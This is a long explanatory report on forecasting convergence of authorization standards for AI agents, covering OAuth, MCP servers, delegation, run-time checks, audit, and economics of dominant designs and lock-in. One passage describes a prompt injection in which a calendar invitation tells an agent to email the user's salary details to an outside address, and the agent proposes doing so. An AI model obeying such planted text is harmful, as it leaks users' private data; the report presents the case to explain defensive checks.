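# Forecasting when security standards for AI agent permissions will converge

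## What it would mean for agent permissions to converge

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions through other software on someone's behalf. Agents read mail, change files and spend money, which requires authority from the person or company whose accounts they use. Agent permissions are the rules and mechanisms for granting, limiting, passing on and withdrawing that authority. The software industry has not settled on one way of doing this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the standards that existed in mid-August 2026 and described the field as "pre-convergent", meaning that no single standard or compatible set of standards covers the whole problem.

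Agent permissions would converge if the companies that build agents and the services that agents use followed the same conventions, just as nearly all websites now encrypt their traffic with the same protocol. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), South (2025) warns that if each vendor invents its own system, developers will have to build the same connections repeatedly, and each system will have its own weaknesses. But an industry can also converge on a weak convention, as it would if most services gave agents a fixed secret key that never expired.

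### What happens when an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so it needs a host program to act. The host gives the model a list of tools, such as a flight search or an email sender, with the name, description and inputs of each. When the model outputs a structured request for a tool, the host runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, where it can influence the next step. Surapani and colleagues count any such request as a tool invocation if it causes a system outside the model to read, write, transmit or otherwise act on information, so looking at a calendar counts as well as charging a card.

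Many tools are now available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification that Anthropic launched in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server, and the part of the AI application that connects to it is called an MCP client.

A service that receives a tool call must authenticate the requester, which means establishing who or what it is, and authorize the request, which means deciding whether that requester may do what it asks. A travel agent program can prove that it is the one a particular user installed and still not be authorized to read her medical records. The model's choice to call a tool doesn't count as authorization either. In the scheme of Surapani and colleagues, the model only proposes an action, and another component has to permit or refuse it.

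### How OAuth grants access

Most current work starts from OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give a program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with sharing passwords. The program had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed. The user could not cut off one program without changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one program exposed everything the password protected.

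Hardt's example is a user who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. The printing service is the client program. The photo site is the service that holds the data. An authorization server, which the photo site trusts, handles the permission:

1. The printing service requests access, normally by sending the user's browser to the authorization server.
2. The user logs in there and approves. The printing service receives a code that stands for her approval.
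3. The printing service sends this code to the authorization server and identifies itself.
4. The authorization server checks the code and the program's identity, and issues an access token.
5. The printing service presents the token to the photo site.
6. The photo site checks the token and, if it is valid, returns the photos.

The token is a string that represents a scope (a named set of permissions, such as viewing photos) and a period of validity. The printing service never receives the password. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use, including a thief, which is one reason to keep their lifetimes short.

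A person takes part in this exchange only at step 2, when she looks at a screen, forms an idea of what the program will do and approves it. That is usually good enough for a printing service.

### One booking, four layers

Surapani and colleagues work through a harder case. A user asks an agent to "book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday" and sets a limit of $1,500. The agent hands the job to a second agent, which has a flight-search tool and a payment tool. The second agent finds a fare of $847 and is about to charge the user's stored card. Four layers of permission affect whether that charge should go through.

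The connection layer determines whether this program may use the payment service at all. The service has to identify the caller and check that it holds a valid token, which is what OAuth does. Without this layer, anyone who finds the service's address can use its tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live customer-records server that was meant for internal use but answered anyone who connected. It held more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

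Delegation concerns whose authority the second agent is using and how much of it the agent received. Ideally, the second agent could show that its authority came from the user through the first agent, and that it covers one flight to Tokyo, on Tuesday, for at most $1,500. Authority should shrink as it passes down this delegation chain, which engineers call attenuation. Without it, the second agent could book another destination or keep paying after the user had cancelled. According to Surapani and colleagues, current tokens do not carry the chain from the user to the second agent, and they found no standard mechanism for withdrawing the payment authority mid-task.

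Even a properly delegated token doesn't establish that a particular charge should happen now. A token whose scope is "make payments" is as valid for $8,470 as for $847. So just before the money moves, a run-time check outside the model has to compare the amount, destination and card with what the user approved. It also has to consider charges together. Two $847 charges would each pass a $1,500 limit but total $1,694, and this could easily happen by accident if the confirmation of the first payment gets lost and the agent tries again. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) includes such retries among the problems that a check on the first call cannot catch.

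The audit layer matters afterwards, when the user sees the charge on her statement and wants to trace it back through both agents to her own request. South writes that services now often log an agent's call in the same way as an action by the user herself. Shared credentials make this worse. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program sends with its requests. A log of such requests identifies the key but not the agent. Even in good records, a digital signature can prove that a particular key approved the purchase, but not that the person understood what she was approving.

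### Why agents strain rules written for apps

OAuth's designers assumed a person at a screen and a program whose developer had fixed its behaviour in advance. An agent may act hours after receiving its instructions, with nobody watching. Asking the user to approve each action works poorly. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction about a budget into hundreds of calls within seconds. A user who has to approve them all will soon do so without thinking. Broad approval in advance avoids the prompts but gives the agent more authority than most of its tasks need.

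A second difficulty is passing authority from one agent to another. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single hand-over well but lacks a way to chain several hand-overs. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) attribute part of the problem to the fact that a token's contents are fixed once the server has issued it, so a chain of agents needs several nested tokens, none of which can adapt as the task changes. Even with only one agent, many parties may be involved. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) points out that a typical MCP deployment is more complex than an exchange between a user and an application, and may cross several organizations.

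Agents also choose their tools as they go. The user states a goal, and different ways of reaching it need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service, but permission to read them does not include permission to send them. Security engineers normally aim for least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. It is an open question how to do this when nobody can fully predict the task's steps. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put it to industry, among other questions, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

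In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an agent may read, such as a web page, document or message, in the hope that the agent will follow them. Surapani and colleagues describe an attack in which a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line with instructions to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then send the email. A run-time check can refuse both actions without recognizing the line as malicious, because the task covered only reading the calendar and because the requests came from untrusted text.

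The location of the check matters, though. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, as it would for a message the user wanted. A check in the agent's host can use the history, but a second agent can bypass it by contacting the email service directly. Surapani and colleagues therefore want checks in both places. That makes this layer awkward to standardize, because the host and the service often belong to different companies, which would have to agree on what information to exchange.

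South thinks OAuth still works well for agents when a user is present and everything happens inside one company's systems. Problems arise when agents work unattended or across company boundaries. The Tokyo booking crosses those boundaries because it involves at least an agent vendor, an airline and a payment firm.

### Three thresholds of convergence

A standard can reach three thresholds of success. The first is publication, when the main vendors accept one stable specification. The second is majority use, when most deployments follow it. The third and most demanding is reached when mainstream software rejects the insecure variants, so a service that keeps them can no longer connect to most of its customers. This threshold matters for security because a careless operator has little reason to upgrade while client software still accepts insecure services.

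Suppose the payment tool in the Tokyo booking sits behind an MCP server. The industry has more or less reached publication for the connection layer. The 28 July revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out a full OAuth exchange between client and server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of MCP developer kits a month. A strict judge might still dispute that the specification is "stable", because it builds on OAuth 2.1, which remains an Internet-Draft, an unfinished document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

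The same layer fails the third threshold. Authorization is "OPTIONAL" under the MCP specification, so the payment server could comply without requiring a login. Client software does not reliably make up for this. Anthropic's *Building Remote MCP Servers*, a help page from 2025, lists support for both "authless" and OAuth-based servers, and Anthropic explains in its later connector documentation how to add fixed credentials, such as API keys, that Claude sends on every request. The user's booking agent could fully follow the published standard and still connect to a poorly protected payment server.

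Some servers could reasonably stay open. A tool that returns public timetables handles little that needs protecting, and South accepts that some uses need no authentication. A sensible refusal rule would allow the flight-search tool and block the payment tool, so client software would need a reliable way to tell them apart.

### Questions that a date can settle

A forecast is only useful if people who disagree about it beforehand can agree afterwards on who was right. It therefore needs a defined population, a measurement, a cut-off and a date. One candidate question is whether more than 80% of public MCP servers will require an OAuth login by the end of 2028.

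As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues reported in May 2026 that, of 7,973 live remote servers, 30.45% used OAuth, 29.00% used a static token or API key, and 40.55% had no authentication. For OAuth use to reach 80% with the same number of servers, every server with a static token or key would have to switch to OAuth, along with about half of those with no authentication.

But *Exposed by Design* (2026), published three months later, found that 380 of the 414 internet-facing servers in its audit lacked OAuth, so only about 8% had it. It's more likely that the two teams found different servers and tested them differently than that usage fell that far in a summer. If a forecast doesn't specify the method of measurement, whether it proves correct could depend on which study is used to judge it.

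Small changes in wording matter just as much. The baseline in the larger study rises to 59.45% if any form of authentication counts, but it may be close to zero if the login has to be free of flaws, because Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one. A plain count also gives a hobbyist's demonstration the same weight as a bank's server, and most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations.

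Similar questions are possible for the other layers, though some are harder to measure.

| Layer | Threshold | A question with a date |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Majority use | Will over 80% of public MCP servers, found by the method of Zhou and colleagues, require OAuth by the end of 2028? |
| Connection | Weak options refused | Will the three most-used agent products block, by default, payment tools that lack a standard login by the end of 2028? |
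| Delegation | Published | Will the IETF publish a finished standard for tokens that identify the user and every agent in the chain by the end of 2028? |
| Run-time checks | Published | Will three of the five largest agent vendors support the same format for permission rules by the end of 2029? |
| Audit | Majority use | Will most companies in a named annual survey be able to trace each agent action to a person and a specific agent by the end of 2029? |

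The easiest forecasting questions to settle are often the least informative. For example, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, plans a practice guide on agent identity. In November 2026, its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the work as soliciting comments ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the name the centre uses there for AI). Anyone could easily check whether the guide had been published by a given date, but its publication would be little evidence of how many companies followed it.

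Standards therefore have twelve possible convergence dates, one for each combination of the four layers and three thresholds. Some layers are already more mature than others. Otsuka and colleagues rate authentication as the most mature part of the field and find that delegation across several agents has barely been addressed. Timing also depends on the setting. Surapani and colleagues find that identity, expiry and audit work fairly well inside one organization but break down between organizations, so rules for a bank's internal agents could be settled years before rules for the Tokyo booking.

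The dates also depend on one another. A run-time check can enforce the $1,500 limit only if the delegation layer has recorded it in a form that the payment service can read, and an audit trail can include the second agent only if that agent had its own identity. Slow progress on delegation would therefore delay both run-time checks and audit trails. Some of the twelve dates may never arrive, because a market can reach majority use and keep accepting the weak option indefinitely.

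## When one design wins and why early choices persist

Economists and management researchers have studied for about fifty years how markets settle on one version of a product, and why they sometimes settle on a poor one. Most of their evidence comes from physical goods such as disk drives and office machines, so it may not all apply to protocols. It can still help a forecaster estimate how often and how fast markets converge, and understand how a weak design can outlast a better one that everybody knows about.

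### Dominant designs

A dominant design is the version of a product that most of a market adopts and that rivals must match. William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the idea in the 1970s. In their account, a new kind of product starts out in many competing forms. Once buyers and makers settle on one, firms compete mainly on cost, and many fail. Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman tested part of this account in 1990 with records from the cement, glass and minicomputer industries. The cement records went back to 1888. Anderson and Tushman found that a technical breakthrough generally led to a single standard unless patents played a large part.

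Hard disk drives show the process in more detail. IBM introduced the first one in 1956. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suarez and Utterback, 1996) traces the dominant design to four later innovations, which appeared between 1973 and 1986. The earliest was IBM's Winchester architecture, which sealed the disks, heads and motors in a dust-free case. Winchester drives made up 1% of new models in 1975, 12% in 1980 and 88% in 1985. In 1983 a new company, Maxtor, announced the first drive with all four features, and by 1990, 98% of drives had them. The number of manufacturers peaked at more than 50 in 1983 and had roughly halved by 1989. Firms that took up the main elements of the design were more than twice as likely to survive as firms that ignored it.

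Disk drives took about 30 years to converge on one design, counting from IBM's first drive, but little more than ten from the Winchester. Forecasts about agent permissions also depend on the starting point, which could be OAuth 2.0 in 2012 or MCP in 2024.

A common objection to this idea is that people can recognize a dominant design only afterwards. The history of disk drives supports this objection. Most early drives used a voice coil motor to move the heads. In 1978 manufacturers began to replace it with a cheaper stepper motor, and by 1982 42% of new models had one. A sensible observer that year might well have expected the stepper motor to become the standard. But it could not position the heads finely enough for denser disks, and by 1987 the vast majority of new drives used voice coil motors again.

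Johann Peter Murmann and Koen Frenken, who reviewed this literature in 2006, found that researchers also disagreed about what counts as a dominant design and at what level of a product to look for one. Whether a market has converged can depend on the level. In the 1980s a company could connect its terminals and computers through a data PBX, a central switch similar to a telephone exchange, or through a local area network (LAN). LANs' share of the combined revenue rose from 58% in 1982 to 91% in 1986, according to History of Computer Communications' *Appendix A*. But several incompatible kinds of LAN, including Ethernet and Token Ring, were still competing, so the market had converged on LANs but not on one kind of LAN. Similarly, every agent vendor could adopt OAuth while each service went on defining its scopes differently.

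In *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson argue that firms often start leaving a market long before a dominant design appears. In their account, the exits begin when a single product sells unexpectedly well and forces every other firm to reposition. A wave of failures among agent-security startups would therefore be poor evidence that a standard had arrived. The dated questions in the previous section avoid this problem, but they don't make the winner easier to identify early.

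### Whether a design emerges, and when

Some markets never produce a dominant design. *The emergence of dominant designs* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2006) therefore estimates, for 63 categories of office products and consumer durables, both the probability that a dominant design emerges and the time it takes if it does.

They used a split-population hazard model. A hazard is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet. An ordinary hazard model treats every category as certain to converge in the end, so those that have not are merely slow. A split-population model allows for a second group that never will. The result is a simple formula:

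P(converged by *t*) = *p* × *F*(*t*)

Here *p* is the probability that a dominant design ever emerges, and *F*(*t*) is the probability that it has emerged by time *t*, given that one ever does. *F* rises from 0 towards 1, so the whole expression levels off at *p*.

A hypothetical market has a 60% chance of ever converging (*p* = 0.6) and, if it does converge, a 50% chance of doing so within five years (*F* = 0.5). Its chance of converging within five years is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, and this eventually rises to 60% over longer periods. Another market with a *p* of 0.3 and a five-year *F* of 1 also has a 30% chance of converging within five years, but its chance stays at 30% after that. The two markets need different ten-year forecasts, so it helps to estimate *p* and *F* separately.

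To fit such a model, a researcher calculates how probable the observed history is for given values of *p* and *F*. A category that converged in year *t* must belong to the group that converges and have done so in that year. A category that is still open at time *t* could be in either group, so its probability is (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *F*(*t*)). The researcher therefore learns only a little about *p* from open categories, because a slow market and a permanently divided one look the same for many years.

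Waiting does provide some evidence, though. If a market has not converged by time *t*, the probability that it ever will falls to

*p*(1 − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *p* × *F*(*t*))

In the market with a *p* of 0.6, the chance of ever getting a dominant design falls from 60% to about 43% after five years without one. A forecaster who moves the expected date back each year without also lowering *p* will overestimate that chance.

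Srinivasan and colleagues also looked at which features of a market went with convergence.

| Feature of the market | Dominant design more likely | Dominant design sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak appropriability | Yes | Yes |
| Less radical product | Yes | Yes |
| Weak network effects | Yes | |
| High spending on research and development | Yes | |
| Many firms in the value net | | Yes |
| De facto standard-setting | | Yes |

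Appropriability is an innovator's ability to keep the profits from an invention, for example through patents or secrecy. Where it is weak, rivals can copy a good design, so the design spreads. This fits Anderson and Tushman's exception for patents. The value net is the set of firms around a product, such as suppliers and makers of add-ons. De facto standard-setting means that a standard emerges from what people buy and use, not from a committee's decision. An open protocol like MCP seems to have at least three of the four features associated with one design winning quickly, because rivals can copy it freely, many firms build around it, and it spread through use. It is harder to say whether it counts as a radical product.

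A more surprising result from Srinivasan and colleagues is that a dominant design emerges less often when a technology has network effects, meaning that each user gets more value from it when others use it too. It seems that network effects should make a dominant design more likely, since an early lead attracts users and the new users extend the lead.

One possible reason is that network effects make winning more valuable, so firms fight harder and buyers wait to see who wins. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives examples. The early announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD. A contest between two designs for 56K modems also seems to have made consumers wait until the industry agreed on a compromise that used parts of both. In mobile phones, neither CDMA nor TDMA won, and each kept a large share of the world market. These cases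 make the finding believable, but they don't establish that waiting and fighting caused it across the 63 categories.

These findings also call for caution because sixty-three categories is a small sample for estimating the effects of half a dozen features on two separate outcomes. The features may also reflect other causes. For example, firms may turn to committees mainly when they already disagree, in which case the disagreement would cause the delay rather than the committee.

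### From durables to protocols

Some differences between durable goods and protocols should raise *p*, and others should lower it. A photocopier works whether or not the office next door has the same model, but a protocol is useless unless the other side supports it. Protocols therefore have unusually strong network effects, which should lower *p*, based on the 2006 results.

A durable good such as a photocopier stays in use until it wears out, while a software company can replace a protocol on millions of machines with one update. That should make *F* rise faster, at least for software that updates itself. A server that a small firm set up and forgot is more like the photocopier, since its protocol is likely to stay in use until the server is replaced.

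Programs can also support several protocols at once with little extra work, which makes it easy to introduce a new protocol but removes the pressure to retire the old one. A dominant design corresponds only to majority use, the second of the three thresholds of convergence. The durables data include nothing comparable to mainstream software refusing to work with the weak option.

It therefore seems reasonable to borrow the formula and treat the findings about market features as hints about direction. The number of years an office product took to converge is a much poorer guide.

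### How committees slow down

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) provides more direct evidence on formal standards. It studied 3,521 Internet-Drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. A working group is a committee with a defined technical task. It approves a draft by "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of its active participants, and a senior steering group then reviews the result. Drafts that became Proposed Standards, the first formal grade of IETF standard, took an average of 774 days, or 2.1 years, from first submission to final revision.

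Simcoe studied how much of this delay came from commercial conflict. Companies may agree that a common standard would benefit everyone, yet each prefers the design it has already built or patented. In his model, each committee member has a proposal and can hold out for a better one. Some delay is useful because the proposals improve, but it becomes excessive when the winner gains more than the others and cannot easily compensate them.

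To test this, he measured the share of email addresses on each working group's mailing list that came from .com and .net domains. He called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercially important technology may also be harder to design, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. He therefore used a control group of documents that the IETF publishes for information or as experiments, without endorsing them. These go through the same process, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to fight over them.

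Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to these documents. The private-sector share grew by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months. The effect was larger for standards closer to applications, where technology was changing faster. Agent authorization is in that part of the internet, and nearly everyone working on it has a product to sell.

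An email domain is a crude measure of someone's interests, and authors can move a contested proposal from the standards track to the informational track. One proposal, a method for finding the names of nearby machines, went through 48 revisions as a candidate standard before it came out as an informational document. Simcoe used several statistical corrections for such switching, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact number of days.

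The 774-day average also includes only successful drafts. About 40% of the drafts in his main sample were never published in the period he tracked. In the formula, the 774 days describe *F*, while the unpublished 40% show that *p* is less than 1. If a working group took up a draft on agent delegation at the end of 2026, the old average would put its final revision in February 2029, just after the end-of-2028 deadline for the previous section's question about delegation tokens.

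Simcoe cites theoretical work by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner in which committees are slower than markets but more likely to reach agreement. In practice, committees and markets often both play a part. Farrell and Simcoe point out that a slow committee can speed up when its members see the market tipping towards one design, and that companies sometimes take a standards war to a committee to end it.

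### How a weak design locks in

Lock-in occurs when a worse option persists because no one gains by switching alone. It can happen without anyone making a mistake.

Suppose a weak design for granting permissions comes out first. It is worth 5 to a newcomer, plus 0.1 for every existing user. A safer design appears later and is worth 7, plus 0.1 for every user of its own. If the weak design has 10 users when the safer one arrives, it is worth 6, so the newcomer picks the safer design at 7. If the weak design has 20 users, the two are equal. Past 20, each newcomer picks the weak design, which makes it more attractive to the next. In general, the weak design wins once its lead in users exceeds the difference in built-in value divided by the gain per user, which here is 2 / 0.1, or 20 users.

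Suppose the weak design grows to 101 users, so that each has 100 others to deal with. It is then worth 15 to each of them. If they all used the safer design, each would get 17, but a user who switches alone gets only 7. So none of them will switch, even if they all know the safer design is better.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out a more general version. In his model, half of the users prefer technology A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. At first, A's lead over B goes up and down at random. If A gets far enough ahead, even users who prefer B choose A, and from then on the lead can only grow.

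The winner in this model may be the worse technology, and a small tax or subsidy will not dislodge it. Even an observer who knows everyone's preferences cannot predict the winner, because it depends on who happens to arrive first. The winner may therefore be hard to forecast early on but easy to forecast soon afterwards.

In Arthur's model, one technology always takes the whole market when network effects are present, but Srinivasan and colleagues found that strong network effects made a dominant design less likely. The results may differ because Arthur, to keep the mathematics simple, left out buyers who can wait and companies that own the technologies. His users must choose immediately because their old equipment has worn out, and no owner can cut a technology's price or promote it. Real buyers of DVD players and modems could wait, and the companies behind the rival designs competed to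 get theirs adopted.

His users also look only at past choices. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, who published a series of papers on network effects from 1985, paid more attention to expectations. Suppose a newcomer expects 50 other people to choose the weak design and none to choose the safer one. The weak design is then worth 10 to her and the safer one 7, even before the weak design has any users. Arthur also concluded, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), that expectations about later users can make lock-in worse. But expectations can also favor the safer design. If the weak design has 30 users and everyone expects the next 50 to choose the safer one, the safer one is worth 12 and the weak one 8. Announcements by large companies can therefore matter well before the product exists.

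### Getting out of lock-in

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines markets where users already have an old technology and can move to a new one only gradually. The first to move lose contact with everyone who hasn't, so they bear most of the burden of the change. This can produce "excess inertia", in which a market stays with the old technology too long. The opposite, "excess momentum", can occur when newcomers rush to the new technology without considering the people they leave stranded on the old one.

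For the 101 users to switch to the safer design, at least 41 of them, about two-fifths, have to move at the same time. Each of the 41 then has 40 others on the safer design and gets 11, down from 15. The 60 who stay behind get only 10.9 and could get 11.1 by moving, so they follow, and in the end everyone has 17. If only 40 moved, the others would gain nothing by following. The first 41 are worse off until the others catch up, and a group would need 82 members to be better off immediately.

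Whether 41 users can coordinate depends on who makes the decision. Independent companies may have no hope of coordinating, but if they all use the same vendor's software, the vendor can move them in a single update.

A converter lets users of one design deal with users of another, which can remove the need for a coordinated switch. In the 1890s the rotary converter connected alternating-current and direct-current electricity systems, so power companies could build alternating-current generators without first replacing every direct-current network. In the worked example, a perfect converter gives a user of the safer design the benefit of all 100 existing users of the weak one. The safer design is then worth 17 to a newcomer and the weak one 15, so newcomers start choosing the safer design at once.

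Most converters are imperfect. A newcomer will choose the stronger design over a weak one with 100 users only if the converter preserves more than 80% of the benefit of dealing with those users. If the weak design has 200 users, the converter has to preserve more than 90%. The converter therefore has to be better when the weak design has had longer to grow.

A program that supports both a safe and a weak protocol works as a converter, because it can connect to everyone. But whenever it uses the weak protocol, the user loses the protection that was the reason for switching. An attacker can sometimes force the program to use the weak one, as happened with old versions of TLS.

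### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of a worse design that a market is said to have locked in. Paul David argued in 1985 that typists learned QWERTY because employers had QWERTY machines, and that employers bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in the 1930s, but almost nobody switched, even though typists who retrained on it recovered the cost within about ten days of full-time work, according to US Navy tests that David cited.

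Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. They pointed out weaknesses in the Navy tests and noted that Dvorak may have been involved in them. They also cited a 1956 US government experiment in which typists retrained on Dvorak did no better than QWERTY typists given extra practice. They argued that if the gain had been so large, some employer would have taken advantage of it. In terms of the worked example, they doubted that the rival was worth 7, and it may have been closer to 5.

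Farrell and Simcoe think the general dispute is hard to settle, because researchers would need cases in which chance gave an early lead to a product of clearly different quality. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) provide some broader evidence in *Does Quality Win?*, which followed 19 markets for personal computer products and services, including word processors, spreadsheets and web browsers, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. They measured quality by reviews in leading computer magazines. Market leadership changed often, usually soon after leadership in quality changed, and the best products dominated more often than the first ones. Network effects increased the advantage of quality.

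One suggested explanation for why a better product wins is that some buyers judge quality for themselves and others copy their colleagues. If enough of those colleagues judge for themselves, the copying spreads the better product.

Studies of early entrants suggest a similar conclusion. In *First in, First out?* (2004), a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, pioneering firms tended to survive for less time where network effects were stronger, although large pioneers and pioneers of radical products did better. Papachristos and van de Kaa (2020) simulated four well-known contests in *A System Dynamics Model of Standards Competition*, including USB, which overcame FireWire's head start, and Wi-Fi, which kept its early lead over HomeRF. No single factor decided the outcomes, and changing the entry dates was not enough to explain them.

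On the whole, this evidence favours Liebowitz and Margolis for ordinary products, where a clearly better rival can often overcome an early lead. But most of the products in the study by Tellis and colleagues came from companies that could advertise them, cut their price and cover users' switching costs out of later profits. Nobody owns an open protocol in that way. The difficulty of capturing profits from a protocol may help it spread, but it also means that nobody has much to gain from compensating the first 41 users.

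### Why security is a special case

The mechanism Tellis and colleagues describe also depends on buyers who can recognize quality. They list speed, reliability and ease of use among the qualities that reviewers judged. A customer notices a slow program on the first day, but may never find out that a program handles access tokens insecurely. If few buyers can tell the difference, everyone else has few good choices to copy.

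Even a buyer who can tell the difference may not care enough. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that many security failures happen because the people who could prevent them do not bear the loss. In one of his examples, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

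A weak design locks in more easily when the losses it causes fall on people other than those who choose it. Suppose the safer design's advantage of 2 comes entirely from preventing thefts. If half of those losses would fall on other people, the person choosing a design counts an advantage of only 1, and the weak design needs a lead of just 10 users to lock in. If all of the losses would fall on others, any lead is enough. The operator of an open MCP server that exposes customer records is in roughly this position, since most of the harm falls on the customers.

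Anderson also explained why companies tend to leave security until later. A company that hopes to win a market with strong network effects needs outside developers to build for its platform, and strict security makes their work harder. The company therefore has an incentive to launch early with weak protection and tighten the rules once it has won the market. By then, many products may depend on the weaker rules.

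A second difficulty applies even if adopters would bear all of their own losses. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examines protocols that may protect no one until others adopt them too. Securing the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic, poses this problem. A network can sign its announcements so that others can detect forgeries, but this does little good unless the others check the signatures. The first adopter therefore pays the full cost and gets almost nothing in return. By 2006 researchers had proposed at least six ways to secure BGP, and internet providers had adopted none of them.

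The delegation layer of agent permissions has the same structure. A token that lists the user and every agent in the chain protects the user only if the service that receives it reads the list. A login on a single server, however, keeps strangers out whatever anyone else does. The connection layer will therefore probably improve sooner than the delegation layer, even if both are equally hard to build.

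A group whose members deal mainly with each other, such as the departments of one bank, can get past the first adopters' problem by adopting a protocol together, so that they benefit at once. A company can also attach the new technology to something people already want, as Sony did when it put a Blu-ray player into the PlayStation.

Software makers can also move users off a weak design by blocking it. Suppose the makers of the software that 60 of the 101 users rely on do this. The weak design is then worth 9 to the other 41, while the safer one would be worth 13, so they have good reason to switch. But for a while the 60 get less than the 15 they had before, and some may leave for a competitor whose software still accepts the weak design. Each company would therefore prefer its rivals to go first, unless they all agree on a date, as the major browser makers did when they dropped the old versions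 of TLS.

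## OAuth from 2007 to 2026

OAuth is the closest precedent for agent permissions because it solved a similar problem for web applications. The large web companies settled on it within about five to seven years, but many services still run it in ways its maintainers advise against.

### One protocol replaces many

Before 2007, a website that wanted a user's photos or contacts from another site often asked for her password for that site. A few large companies offered safer methods, such as Google's AuthSub and Yahoo's BBAuth, but each company's method was different. A developer connecting to several of them had to write separate code for each.

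A small group of web developers used these methods as models for a protocol that anyone could adopt. *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010) dates the stable version of OAuth 1.0 to October 2007, although the final text came out that December. In *OAuth Core 1.0 Final Draft is out*, co-author Chris Messina urged websites to replace their proprietary protocols with OAuth. By April 2009, Google, Yahoo, Netflix and Twitter were among the services using it.

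### How OAuth 1.0 signed requests

In OAuth 1.0, the printing service from the earlier example holds two secrets. It receives one when its developer registers with the photo site, and the other, along with a token, when the user approves access. It then takes these steps each time it asks for a photo:

1. It writes out the request's method, address and parameters in a fixed order, with the time and a random value called a nonce.
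2. It computes a signature from this text and the two secrets.
3. It sends the request, the token and the signature, but not the secrets.
4. The photo site, which knows the same secrets, repeats the calculation and compares the results. It also refuses any nonce that it has already seen.

A thief who copies one of these requests gets the token but not the secrets, so he cannot use the token to request a different photo. But both sides have to write out the text identically. If the printing service encodes one character differently, the signatures don't match and the request fails. These failures made OAuth 1.0 frustrating for developers.

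As Hammer-Lahav notes, the signature also did not cover most of the request's headers or most kinds of content in its body. OAuth 1.0 had a "PLAINTEXT" option, in which the client sent the secrets themselves and relied on an encrypted connection to hide them. The 2007 specification only recommended encryption for this option, but the 2010 text required it.

### The 2009 flaw and its repair

The first serious attack on OAuth exploited the user's approval, so signatures did not prevent it. On 22 April 2009, Payne (2009) told developers in *Twitter's official comment on our disabling of OAuth* that Twitter had switched OAuth off while the major providers worked together on a fix. The public advisory followed a day later, and Willison (2009) called the flaw "a show-stopper" in *23rd April 2009*.

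CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009) quotes the advisory's account of the attack. Applied to the photo example, the attack begins when an attacker logs into his own account at the printing service and starts to connect it to the photo site. He saves the approval link instead of following it, then persuades a victim to click on it. She sees the photo site's real approval page, which names the real printing service, so she has no way of noticing the attack, and she approves. The attacker then completes the process, which gives his printing account access to her photos.

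The repaired version, OAuth 1.0a, came out in June 2009. The photo site now sent a one-time code back through the browser of the person who approved access, and the printing service needed this code to finish. The printing service also had to set the return address at the start, a change that *Updating Ruby OAuth Consumers to 1.0a* (mojodna, 2009) had already explained to programmers in May. The attacker's link no longer gave him access, because the code went to the printing service through the victim's browser.

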